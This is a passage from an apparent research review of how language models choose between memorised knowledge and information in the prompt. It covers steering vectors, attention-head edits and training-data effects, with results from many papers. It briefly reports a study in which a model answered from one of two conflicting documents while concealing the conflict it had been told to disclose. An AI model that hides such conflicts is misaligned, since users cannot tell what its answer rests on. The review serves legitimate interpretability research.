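The researchers also applied the NQ-Swap vectors to seven harder benchmarks, but only to make models use the prompt more. The largest gains were on RGB, a set of 100 questions paired with deliberately false retrieved passages. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%, Gemma's from 71% to 88%, Qwen3's from 72% to 79% and Mistral's from 81% to 86%. Answers score on RGB by repeating the passage, so a higher score means more false answers. For example, Llama correctly named Andy Murray as the 2013 Wimbledon champion before steering and named Dominic Thiem afterwards.

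Gains were mostly smaller on tasks where the prompt contained useful information:

- On CRAG, which supplies realistic search results, Llama rose from 23.7% to 25.8%.
- On LoCoMo, which asks about facts from long conversations, it rose from 8.5% to 13.2%. Qwen3 gained much more on a related benchmark, LoCoMo-Plus (28.2% to 45.4%).
- On IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys formatting rules, Llama rose from 33.6% to 35.0%.

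These tests suggest that the direction is related to using the prompt in general. They can't show whether models are easier to push toward the prompt than away from it, because nobody pushed them toward memory on the same tasks. The paper's examples from these benchmarks list positive strengths, which push toward memory under its formula. Presumably the researchers flipped the sign for these tests.

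### What a fair test would measure

An experiment that could settle whether reinforcing is easier than overriding would need the following.

1. **The default for each question.** The test should include many questions on which the model follows memory before any push, and many on which it follows context.

2. **Pushes of equal size in both directions, at several strengths.** *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares two steering methods by how much they change the activation, not by the number that multiplies the vector. The same rule should apply to the two directions. Because equal changes can still leave one activation further outside the normal range, as with Lou and colleagues' vector, researchers should also measure that distance.

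3. **Log-odds for each question.** *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of a line relating steering strength to the average difference between two answers' raw scores, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. For this purpose, researchers should fit separate lines for positive and negative strengths. A single line through both would average away any asymmetry.

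4. **Each answer's probability on its own.** *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) separates how far a push promotes wanted text from how far it demotes unwanted text. In a knowledge conflict, that would distinguish a push that makes "Paris" more likely from one that only makes "Lyon" less likely. Invalid outputs should stay in the total.

5. **Damage to other abilities at every strength.** Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods of controlling two Gemma 2 models and tracked side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. As steering got stronger, its intended effect and its side effects generally grew together. Comparing the two directions at a single strength could therefore reward whichever one happened to do more damage.

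With these measurements, "easier" could be defined as a larger change in log-odds from a push of the same size, or as the same change with less damage. These two measures might give different results, and a developer would probably care more about the second. Lou and colleagues have already run their models across a full range of steering strengths on NQ-Swap and MacNoise, so much of the work would be saving the probabilities of both answers and sorting the questions by their unsteered result.

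## Does the asymmetry disappear when a model has no default?

If the asymmetry comes from a model's default, a model with no default should respond equally to pushes in both directions. The one experiment here on knowledge sources found nearly equal responses in a small model. The prediction holds less well outside knowledge conflicts. Models that choose evenly between two groups of people in moral dilemmas often respond much more to a push toward one group than to an equivalent push toward the other. Models are also easier to steer into English than out of it, although both pushes oppose what they were doing.

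### What an even split can show

A model that follows each source half the time has equal room to move in both directions, so the choice of measure matters much less. In the log-odds model, a push of 2 takes a 50% rate to 88%, and a push of −2 takes it to 12%. Either way, the target source gains 38 points, which is 76% of its headroom. By contrast, Miehling and colleagues could hardly push Phi-3-mini further toward one end of the openness scale because its answers were already so close to that end.

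An asymmetry in an evenly split model would therefore suggest a cause other than the default. Symmetry would be weaker evidence, because it would appear whether defaults create resistance or only create unequal starting points.

Even when a model chooses each source equally often, its choices of one can be firmer than its choices of the other. The totals can then favour one direction even if both pushes affect every question equally, as in the earlier five-question examples.

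### Two documents that disagree

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In one example, the first document dates Irish independence to 1922 and the second to 1985. Their main model was Qwen3.5-0.8B. Without the documents, it gave neither document's answer to 1,131 of 1,386 questions, so most of these conflicts were between the two documents, with little interference from the model's memory.

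The steering vector was the average activation when the model answered from the second document minus the average when it answered from the first. The researchers added it at layer 13 of 24, with the same strength in both directions. They tested it on 100 new questions, each with the documents in both orders.

| | Push toward second document | Push toward first document |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rate, unsteered | 51.5% | 48.5% |
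| Target's rate, steered | 74.7% | 67.8% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23.2 | 19.3 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Answers that switched to the target | 41 of 97 (42%) | 35 of 103 (34%) |

A random vector left the second document's rate between 51.0% and 52.3%. The push toward the second document did slightly better on every measure, but the 8-point difference in switching is within the margin of error of about 13 points for 200 answers. So the responses may be symmetric, or the second document may have a moderate advantage that the test was too small to detect.

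The split is even partly because the researchers chose a balanced set of questions for this test, but it may also reflect the model's own behavior. For another part of the study, they drew 675 "resistant" and 675 "compliant" answers from a benchmark of 1,500 questions. If those labels correspond to the two documents, as they seem to, Qwen followed each document at least 45% of the time.

The bigger limitation is that Qwen lacked a default only on average. It always output its most probable token, so it had a definite answer to each question before any push. Every switched answer therefore overrode the one the model would have given otherwise. The experiment found little difference between overriding the first document and overriding the second, but it can't show whether reinforcing the model's existing answer would have been easier than either.

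To connect the symmetry to the missing default, the researchers would need to repeat the test on a model that has one. Their second model, Gemma 3 1B, was a good candidate. Of the 238 answers used to build its vector, 163 came from the second document, so if a default causes the asymmetry, Gemma should be easier to push toward that document. But they used a much lower strength (0.05, against 3 for Qwen), and only 28 of 960 answers switched, compared with 2 for a random vector. Of those 28, 27 switched in the intended direction, which shows that the vector works. The researchers don't break the switches down by target, and 28 would be too few to compare anyway.

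Larger models could also serve, because many of them favour one document. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect document. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct document first and 71.4% with it second. Since every answer agrees with one document or the other, the models followed the first document about 56% of the time and the correct one about 77%. For Qwen3.5-9B, order changed accuracy by only 2.1 points, so it has almost no default by position, but it has a strong default towards the correct document, which it followed about 83% of the time. Researchers who want a model with no default therefore have to check every way of labelling the sources that might matter, including by position and by correctness.

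### Choosing a document without saying so

The main finding of *Hidden Commitment* is that Qwen usually settles on one document without mentioning that the other disagrees. Asked when the first Pokémon game came out, with one document giving 1996 and the other 1989, it answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict, though the prompt had told it to describe any disagreement first. With instructions like these, it mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of 1,500 answers, and in 22.4% it also declined to pick a side. A language model applied these labels, which *Hidden Commitment* describes as noisy near the boundaries.

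A model can therefore split evenly across questions without being uncertain about any one of them. Someone reading a single answer can't tell that the knowledge sources conflicted, let alone that a steering vector determined which one the model used.

Assefa and Cho partly corrected this with a separate vector built from answers that did mention a conflict. They tried it on 109 questions where the prompt had asked for disclosure and Qwen had given a plain one-sided answer. At the higher of two strengths, 29 of the answers mentioned the conflict. Adding another vector, meant to stop the model from settling on one side, raised this to 46 of the 109.

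### Moral choices with no preference to begin with

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) measured asymmetry in far more cases, but none involves knowledge sources. The researchers asked models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. They then added a cue favouring one group, such as a survey result or the user's own preference, and repeated the test with the cue favouring the other. Asymmetry is the difference between the two resulting changes in log-odds.

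The same procedure was run on two existing benchmarks. BBQ asks questions that invite stereotypes, such as whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. DailyDilemmas poses everyday choices, where the cues favoured a value such as honesty. A case counts as neutral if the model's unprompted rate of choosing either option is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

| Test | Neutral cases | Neutral cases with an asymmetry | After correction for multiple tests |
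|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives | 135 | 44.4% | 43.0% |
| BBQ | 28 | 39.3% | 28.6% |
| DailyDilemmas | 147 | 8.8% | 3.4% |

Chance would produce about 5% in the third column, so DailyDilemmas shows little. The life-saving result is much harder to attribute to chance. The share was 45.8% among cases where the unprompted rate was within five points of 50%, so a loose definition of neutral doesn't explain the result either. In one of these cases, Grok 4.1 Fast showed no detectable preference between men and women. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time.

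In the audit's life-saving test, models that did have a preference were generally easier to push further toward the option they already favoured, as the default account predicts. But the correlation between preference and easier direction was weak (0.26), and on BBQ it was negative (−0.37), so stronger preferences tended to be easier to reverse. For DailyDilemmas, the paper reports the correlation as −0.36 in one place and 0.07 in another.

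The asymmetry reversed most clearly on BBQ questions about who had an undesirable trait. The models picked the low-income person 68% of the time. Cues toward the high-income person cut this to 49%, while cues toward the low-income person raised it only to 71%. In log-odds, the cues shifted the models' choices by 0.79 against the stereotype and 0.14 toward it. Within each test, the strength of a model's preference explained at most 12% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry.

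These results rule out a general law that a model with no preference responds equally to pushes toward either side, at least when the pushes are sentences in a prompt. It is less clear whether the results apply to steering vectors, because two sentences with the names swapped aren't necessarily equal pushes. A request to favour the rich can be worded the same way as a request to favour the poor, but a model trained to avoid discrimination may treat them very differently. GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose to save old people over young ones 42% of the time. This fell to 11% when the user preferred the young, and it fell to 26% even when the user preferred the old.

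Such backfires made up 26.1% of the significant effects when a cue opposed the model's preference and 13.1% when the cue matched it. Many of the reasoning traces behind them mention fairness or discrimination. So preferences may seem harder to override partly because of how models interpret the request.

The neutral cases may also include an uneven mix of firm and close choices. Models that reasoned first saved the larger group in 97% of cases, so their 50% rates for men or for women came mostly from firm choices based on group size.

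### Into English and out of it

*Steering the Language Axis* uses steering vectors, but it doesn't concern knowledge sources either. It covers seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. It builds a vector from sentences in two languages and adds it at many layers and strengths. An output counts as a success if it scores at least 0.8 for the target language and isn't too repetitive. The table gives the share of successful outputs across all the settings.

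| Model and other language | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 1B, Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 9B, Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 8B, Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 12B, Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite 8B, Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2B, Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 1B, Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

English was the easier target in all eight comparisons. The scoring exaggerates the difference for Chinese because it counts Chinese characters. Even without steering, Qwen 2B's replies to Chinese prompts were only 89% Chinese characters, so a push toward Chinese had little margin above the 80% threshold. A push toward English only had to keep Chinese characters below 20%, which almost any text in the Latin alphabet would do. The Spanish comparisons used a language classifier instead, which avoids this problem,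 and English was still the easier target. Prompting showed the same pattern, with plain instructions getting Qwen 2B to switch from English to Chinese 83% of the time and from Chinese to English every time.

Without steering, Qwen 2B replied in the language of the prompt, so English was not its default. Steering it from Chinese to English overrides that behaviour just as much as steering it from English to Chinese does. The study still found one override easier than the other, as in Farahani and colleagues' comparison of copying and recall.

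These models do seem to revert to English when something disturbs them. Removing the language component from Qwen 2B's activations at layer 24 cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%, and random pushes moved some of the larger Qwen models toward English. English therefore looks more like a fallback than a default, and some of the successful steering toward it may be simple disruption.

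If the special status of English causes the asymmetry, steering should be more balanced between two other languages. In the Chinese–Spanish tests, steering worked in both directions and neither language had a consistent advantage. This fits the explanation, but the tests covered only the two smallest models, and steering Qwen toward Spanish worked over a narrower range of settings than steering it toward Chinese. The results show that the pattern seen with English doesn't extend to every language pair, but they don't establish that steering between Chinese and Spanish is symmetric.

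We can run the same check on knowledge sources by pushing a model in a random direction during a conflict and seeing which source it reverts to. Assefa and Cho's random vector barely changed Qwen's split between the two documents, so Qwen doesn't seem to revert to either document the way models revert to English. When memory conflicts with context, a source that models revert to under disturbance would be easier to steer toward, whether or not it was their default.

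## What inside the network decides between sources?

Researchers first attributed the choice between sources to specialised parts of the network, some that copied from the context and others that recalled facts. They later found that the same part can do either job, depending on the prompt. They also found directions in the activations that affect the choice, so that changing the value along them changes which source the model uses. These directions are the best available explanation of why a model has a default source, but they account for only part of the choice, and a direction that works on one task may have little effect on another.

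### Heads for copying and heads for recall

An attention block consists of many **attention heads** working in parallel. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's activation. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, has 1,200 heads. Since they all add to the same running total, researchers can calculate how much one head's output raises or lowers the score of a particular answer.

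Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied this question using prompts that gave a false capital, such as London for Poland. In Pythia-1.4b, they found one attention head that promoted the memorised capital and another that promoted the one in the prompt. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 while the model ran raised the share of answers that matched the prompt from 26% to 86%. Amplifying the same head raised the share that matched the memorised capital only from 43% to 50%.

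Pythia answered these questions from memory by default, yet the override changed the log-odds of its target by 2.88, while the reinforcement changed them by only 0.28. This looks like early evidence that copying is easier to induce than recall, and it goes against the claim that models are easier to push toward the source they already prefer. But the two edits aren't comparable, because reversing the head's output makes it suppress the remembered answer instead of promoting it, while amplifying the output only strengthens an effect that was already there. The head also seems to be less general than its name suggests. Yu and colleagues found that it mostly promotes geographical words, and on facts about other subjects the same edit made both kinds of answer less common.

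Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, searched for such heads in eight models. They ran each model on a conflict prompt and on a copy with the false answer blanked out. Then they put one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how the balance between the two answers changed. After scoring every head this way, they switched off the ones that pushed the model away from the source they wanted. On questions about capitals, this raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7% when the target was memory, and the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8% when it was context.

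Neither direction looks much harder on average, but the default source made some difference in individual models. GPT-2 XL defaulted to memory. Switching off heads could raise its memory answers from 59.2% to 97.9%, but its context answers only from 40.8% to 68.9%. GPT-J defaulted to context. Its context answers reached 99.3% and its memory answers 93.3%, though its memory answers rose more (55.8 points against 36.8).

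One of their side experiments suggests that a single answer can depend on both sources. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about a capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt suggested that the model copied this answer from the text and that memory affected only which statement it copied.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined the attention heads that favour a model's memory over its prompt. The test prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, two heads accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in favour of the true answer, Apple. Both attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise Apple's. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers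 from 4% to 50%. This fits Farahani and colleagues' later description of recall as suppression.

The result depends heavily on the model and the questions. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced it in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B (*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025). But in Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the strongest copying head or boosting the two strongest recall heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Even in GPT-2, the edit worked mainly on questions about cars, computers and the internet. Many of the car and computer questions name a product that reveals the answer, such as the Honda Aviator.

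Changing the wording worked about as well as editing the attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 gave the true answer 50% of the time, compared with 46% after the edit to the heads. With both changes, 94% of the answers that matched either source were true. But more than 1,300 of the 4,329 replies now matched neither source, so lowering the score of the copied answer doesn't always make the model give the remembered one.

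### One head, two jobs

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether attention heads keep their roles when the type of conflict changes. They gave Google's Gemma 2B either one false sentence or a coherent false paragraph, then asked it for a capital. The model gave the capital it had learned in training 15.1% of the time after a sentence and 1.1% of the time after a paragraph.

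They then set the output of one head at a time to zero. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context answer when the prompt contained one false sentence. The figures are changes in the answers' probabilities, in percentage points.

| Head removed | Sentence: context answer | Sentence: memory answer | Paragraph: context answer | Paragraph: memory answer |
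|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

With a false sentence, removing either of the heads in the last two rows made the model more likely to follow the context. With a paragraph, it made the model more likely to answer from memory. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although under Jin and colleagues' definition a head that opposes the context answer would be a memory head. The roles reverse whichever name is used.)

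Li and colleagues call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that an influential head can contribute to both. A head's output depends on the activations it receives, which already include the output of earlier heads, so edits that help individually can work against each other. When the model was given a false paragraph, the probability of the memory answer was 3%. Removing the head with the largest effect raised it to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%. Removing the top ten raised it to only 14%, even though removing any one of them alone had increased it.

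Their solution is a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice":

1. Using as few as four examples, find heads that help the desired source when amplified or reduced. Keep only those that do no harm in any of the kinds of conflict tested, and choose the best few.
2. Run the model on the prompt without changing anything, and save the output of each chosen head.
3. Run it again. Add a multiple of the saved output at each head, positive for heads that should be amplified and negative for heads that should be reduced.

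An invented example shows why the second run helps. Suppose an early head enables a later one to copy, and the later head adds 6 to the score of the copied answer and 2 to that of the remembered answer. If we remove the early head, the later one recalls instead, adding 0 to the copied answer and 7 to the remembered one. If we remove both heads in a single run, the later head adds nothing to either score, so the new support for the remembered answer is lost. JuICE also cancels the early head, but instead of removing the later head, it subtracts the output that head produced in the untouched run. The later head's net contribution is then 0 − 6 = −6 for the copied answer and 7 − 2 = 5 for the remembered one.

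The next table gives the share of correct answers from memory, averaged over six subjects. The one-run version uses the same approach without the saved outputs.

| Model and prompt | No push | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, no conflict | 78.1% | 76.7% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2B, false sentence | 11.3% | 59.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemma 2B, false paragraph | 0.2% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, no conflict | 82.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
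| Llama 2 7B, false sentence | 25.9% | 74.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, false paragraph | 0.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |

The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capitals, but the method also worked on questions about authors, athletes and companies. When they pushed toward context on five other datasets, average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma and from 34.9% to 66.6% in Llama 2. These figures can't show which direction is easier, because the two directions were tested on different questions.

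The paragraph results show that a strong default isn't necessarily hard to override. Gemma almost never answered from memory after a false paragraph, yet with JuICE it gave nearly as many correct answers as it did with no passage. A cruder intervention may fail because its parts cancel each other out, rather than because the default is hard to override.

The researchers also analysed a simplified two-layer model that can both recall facts and complete repeated patterns. Its second layer has a single head that does both jobs. When the two conflict, the model answers from memory if

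exp(*C*₂)*C*₄ > exp(*C*₁)*C*₃

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it promotes each answer. Taking logarithms, the model defaults to memory when (*C*₂ − *C*₁) + ln(*C*₄/*C*₃) is positive. A default can therefore arise from unequal strengths within one head, without separate parts for each source.

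### The context-sensitivity knob

If the same heads can serve either source, something in their input must determine which one they serve. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) looked for it using pairs of prompts that each contained a false statement and a question. The prompts in a pair differed only in their instruction, which was either to ignore the context or to listen only to the context.

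They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples to follow these instructions reliably. They measured success by *pair accuracy*, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the memory answer under one instruction and the context answer under the other. The fine-tuned model scored about 95%.

Next, they transferred attention outputs at the last token from one prompt to the other. Transferring the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The answers became readable only in later layers, and layer 24 was essential for producing both. This suggests that the model selects a source before it retrieves the answer. It may also explain the heads with two roles, since a later head could read which source was selected and retrieve the answer from it.

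To find the setting, they trained a single direction *u*, a vector of length 1, at layer 16. The training searched for the direction along which exchanging values between the two prompts would best exchange their answers. They could then remove the instruction from the prompt and control the model with

*h′* = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *cu*

Here *u*·*h* is the activation's current value along the direction. The formula replaces that value with *c*. The researchers used *c* = −6 for memory and *c* = 6 for context.

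An ordinary steering vector shifts every prompt by the same amount, but this knob moves each prompt as far as needed to reach a chosen setting. For example, a prompt that starts at 2, on the context side, moves 4 to reach the context setting and 8 to reach the memory setting. Unequal starting points can make a fixed push look stronger in one direction than the other, and the knob removes that effect.

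With the knob and no instruction, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so the measure doesn't show whether the remaining errors came from one direction or both.

The same direction also worked in some related models. In the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not had the extra fine-tuning, it reached 73%, well above what the written instructions achieved. In the base model, which has no assistant training, it worked better than in the fine-tuned model when the prompt included ten examples, but scored 0% without them. It worked poorly in a fine-tuned version of the base model. The researchers used the same method to find separate directions for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and these also carried over to related models. Different model families therefore seem to have directions that play a similar role, but there is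 no evidence that one family's direction works in another.

Fine-tuning probably didn't create the knob, since the knob also works in models without that training. But the researchers found it by contrasting explicit instructions, so it may be how a model carries out an instruction to ignore the context. Something else may decide when there is no such instruction. Successful steering with the knob can't rule this out, because it doesn't show how a model normally decides.

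### Exchanging natural values

Shih and colleagues tried to close that gap by keeping a false claim the same and changing how authoritative it sounded. One prompt says "The grass is definitely purple", and another says "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". The model then completes "The grass is", and its answer is whichever of 12 colours gets the highest score.

The researchers tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 models. To find an authority direction, they used prompts in which the claim was true, so that context and memory agreed. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority ones. Because these prompts contained no conflict, the direction can't simply record which source won.

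They then took matched pairs of prompts with false claims and exchanged only their values along this direction. If *z* is a prompt's own value, *z*′ is its partner's value and *s* is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

*h′* = *h* + (*z*′ − *z*)*s*

They repeated the exchange at eight layers. Every inserted value came from an ordinary run of the model, so the exchange tests whether natural variation along the direction affects the answer.

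The exchange closed 68% of the difference between high- and low-authority prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Exchanging values along random directions closed almost none of it. These percentages sound larger than they are, because the score adds the effects of two exchanges and divides by the difference once:

[(rise in low-authority prompts) + (fall in high-authority prompts)] / (original difference)

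Suppose a model follows 90% of authoritative claims and 14% of rumours, a difference of 76 points. A perfect exchange would raise one rate by 76 points and lower the other by 76, for a score of 200%. A score of 68% means the two rates change by an average of about 26 points, or 34% of the difference. If we halve the scores so that a perfect exchange counts as 100%, the direction accounts for between 15% and 34% of the effect of authority, depending on the model.

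The evidence that the effect is specific to authority is also uneven. In Qwen, the effect was seven times as large as the effect of the best control direction with the same pattern of variation as the activations. In Llama it was only 1.2 times as large, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. Using four directions in Qwen instead of one raised the average effect per exchange from 33% to 84% of the difference on new colour facts. But directions built from shuffled authority labels did at least as well in 66 of 99 attempts, so the extra effect may have little to do with authority.

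### A direction can be readable without being used

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the direction works on other questions. They made a second task about what objects are made of, and varied where the direction and the exchanged values came from.

| Task tested | Direction from | Values from | Score (maximum 200%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Materials | Materials | 57% |
| Materials | Colours | Materials | 9% |
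| Materials | Materials | Colours | 68% |
| Colours | Colours | Colours | 74% |
| Colours | Materials | Colours | 21% |

A direction taken from one task had much less effect on the other task than that task's own direction. But values from the colour task worked well when inserted along the materials direction. Average values for high or low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The model seems to use a similar high-or-low setting in both tasks but represent it along a different direction in each.

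A third test used two sets of facts, one about US states and one about countries. A direction learned on one set distinguished high from low authority on the other almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.995). Authority changed the rate of following the context by 45 to 49 percentage points, but swapping values along this direction at any single layer changed it by at most 3.8 points.

This isn't conclusive, because single-layer exchanges had smaller effects on colours too, and the researchers didn't try the eight-layer version here. They got stronger evidence by adding redundant statements to the prompt, such as that each place is itself, which left the facts unchanged. The effect of authority on the answer fell from 45 to 12 points for countries and from 49 to 6.5 for states, even though the activations kept about 90% of the authority signal.

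A direction based on a claim's wording, its source's credibility, the evidence cited or the degree of consensus could also steer responses to the other three. But some of these kinds of authority had little influence to begin with. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's rate of following the claim by only about one percentage point.

### Pushing toward and away from context

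Shih and colleagues also used the authority direction as an ordinary steering vector in Qwen2.5-7B. They added it to low-authority prompts and subtracted it from high-authority ones.

| | Toward context | Away from context |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Low authority | High authority |
| Strength | 4 | 3 |
| Rate of following context | 14% to 76% | 90% to 6% |
| Change in log-odds | +2.97 | −4.95 |
| Change per unit of strength | +0.74 | −1.65 |

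Per unit of strength, pushing the model away from context had about 2.2 times the effect of pushing it toward context. We would expect the opposite if copying were easier to induce than recall. But the model rejected most rumours and accepted most authoritative claims, so this again compares two pushes against what the model already preferred.

The 2.2 doesn't measure how much more sensitive individual questions are, though. In a separate run, the researchers added the vector to 300 low-authority prompts at a strength of 3. The context answer's raw score rose by an average of 5.96 and the memory answer's fell by 8.17. Together, these changes shifted the log of the ratio between their probabilities by 14.13, or 4.71 per unit of strength. The estimate from the rate of following the context is only 0.74 per unit, because a question affects that rate only when a different colour becomes the most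 likely answer. There is no matching figure for pushes away from context, so we can't tell whether individual questions respond more strongly in that direction.

The strengths used are also well outside the natural range. If the direction accounted for the whole effect of authority, a strength of 1 would be enough to make the model treat a typical rumour as an authoritative claim.

Finally, if a model follows the context 6% of the time, the remaining 94% of its answers could be any of the other 11 colours. Most of them are probably correct, but the 6% rate alone doesn't show that. Farahani and colleagues' models often stopped copying without recalling the true answer.

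### Switching recall on and off

A model can also fail to use its memory even when the prompt contains no answer to copy. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained small models on the capitals of fictional countries, always worded as "The capital of X is Y". Afterwards, Pythia-410M completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the facts they tested, but got none right when the prompt was "- Capital of X:".

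Another copy of the model was first trained on different countries' capitals in five formats, then given the same training on the new facts. It got 97.7% of the new facts right in the list format, which wasn't used to train either copy. So the first copy had stored the facts but couldn't retrieve them from that prompt.

Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the activation just before the answer. Replacing the list prompt's activation with the sentence prompt's raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement cut accuracy on the sentence prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%. Using a random activation of the same size did not restore accuracy, and neither did replacing the activation at the country's name.

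The replacement restores the answer without supplying it. An activation from a question about another country restored 95.1% of the answers, and one from a question about currencies restored 94.6%. Adding a single direction, built from prompts that didn't mention capitals, restored 92.1%. At early layers, much of the effect came from replacing a colon with the word "is". By layer 6, replacements that contained a country restored at least 70%, compared with 2% for one that didn't.

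The switch depends less on this one direction in a model with stronger pretraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 60.3% of the list prompts correctly, and adding the direction raised this to 99.3%. But a replacement with that direction removed still reached 94.4%, so Qwen has other ways to retrieve the facts.

These prompts contain no false passage, so the experiment doesn't show what determines which source a model uses. It does suggest that a push toward memory can also fail because the model has stored the fact but isn't in a state to retrieve it. Researchers should therefore test a model's recall with the same question format they use in the conflict test. Otherwise they may count a retrieval failure as a preference for context.

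Farahani and colleagues couldn't restore recall by pushing at the last token, but Jang and colleagues could, perhaps because their prompts offered no rival answer to copy.

### Which explanation of the default fits best?

A default could be the side of a memory-to-context axis on which most prompts start. Equal pushes would then have equal effects, as in the simple log-odds model, and only the starting points would differ. Two findings support this account: the knob can switch the answer either way by changing one number at one layer before the model retrieves the answer, and an average value for high or low authority works across tasks. However, the weak effect of the colour direction on materials suggests that the axis isn't the same for every task. Most of authority's effect also doesn't go through the direction Shih and colleagues found.

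Another possibility is that copying and recall take different routes, one of which is easier to switch on or block. The heads that favour memory by suppressing the copied answer fit this explanation, and so does a model that knows a fact but can't retrieve it from a list. Unequal routes would explain why the position of a push matters so much. But they don't make one source easier to push toward in general. Yu and colleagues and Farahani and colleagues found it easier to push toward context, while Lou and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Moving Lou and colleagues' push by half a layer changed which direction was easier in two models. The routes also overlap, since some heads serve both sources.

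The default could instead reflect a learned estimate of each source's reliability, as Tang and colleagues suggest. The authority experiment shows that models represent how reliable a claim sounds and that this affects their answers. But it varied the wording of claims within one kind of source, so it didn't test whether a model generally trusts text over memory, or images over text. Such an estimate could work by setting the offset, which would make the two explanations compatible.

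The evidence best supports an offset as the explanation for which source wins, and unequal routes as the explanation for why a particular kind of push works better in one direction. The evidence for a general estimate of reliability is weaker. The offset account also predicts that two questions that start equally far from the point where the answer switches should need equally strong pushes, even if one starts on the memory side and the other on the context side. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

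## Where does the default come from in training?

Every stage of training can change which source a model prefers. Pretraining can produce a default toward memory or toward context, depending on the training text. Instruction tuning can reverse that default, though studies disagree about the direction. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that is rewarded, but only if the model already produces it often enough to receive the reward. This makes a strong default hard to train away, though the reason may be unrelated to the asymmetry seen in steering.

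### Building a default from scratch

The best evidence on pretraining comes from *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models on biographies of 50,000 invented people and changed one property of the text at a time. When documents described each person only once, the models learned to recall the facts but couldn't use a passage about someone new. When documents described each person twice in different words, the models learned to do both, since they could predict the second description by copying from the first. But when a passage contradicted a fact from training, these models consistently followed the passage, even if they had learned the fact well.

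The researchers then put errors into the earlier descriptions. With an error rate of only 1%, the models first preferred context, then shifted toward memory as training went on. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that copying from a description with 1% errors is right at most 99% of the time, so memory becomes more reliable once its accuracy exceeds 99%.

With this shift, the models became worse at using passages about people they had never seen, and by the end of training they answered only 31.5% of questions about them correctly. When the researchers made some people much more common in the training text than others, the figure rose to 84.0%, probably because the models still needed the passages for the rare people. These models came to default to memory for the most common 5% of people but kept defaulting to context for the rarest 5%. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context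 Learning in Transformers* (2022) had found a similar balance in a simpler classification task. Networks could both recall from memory and learn from context at the degree of skew that Kim and colleagues used, but they lost the ability to learn from context when the skew was greater.

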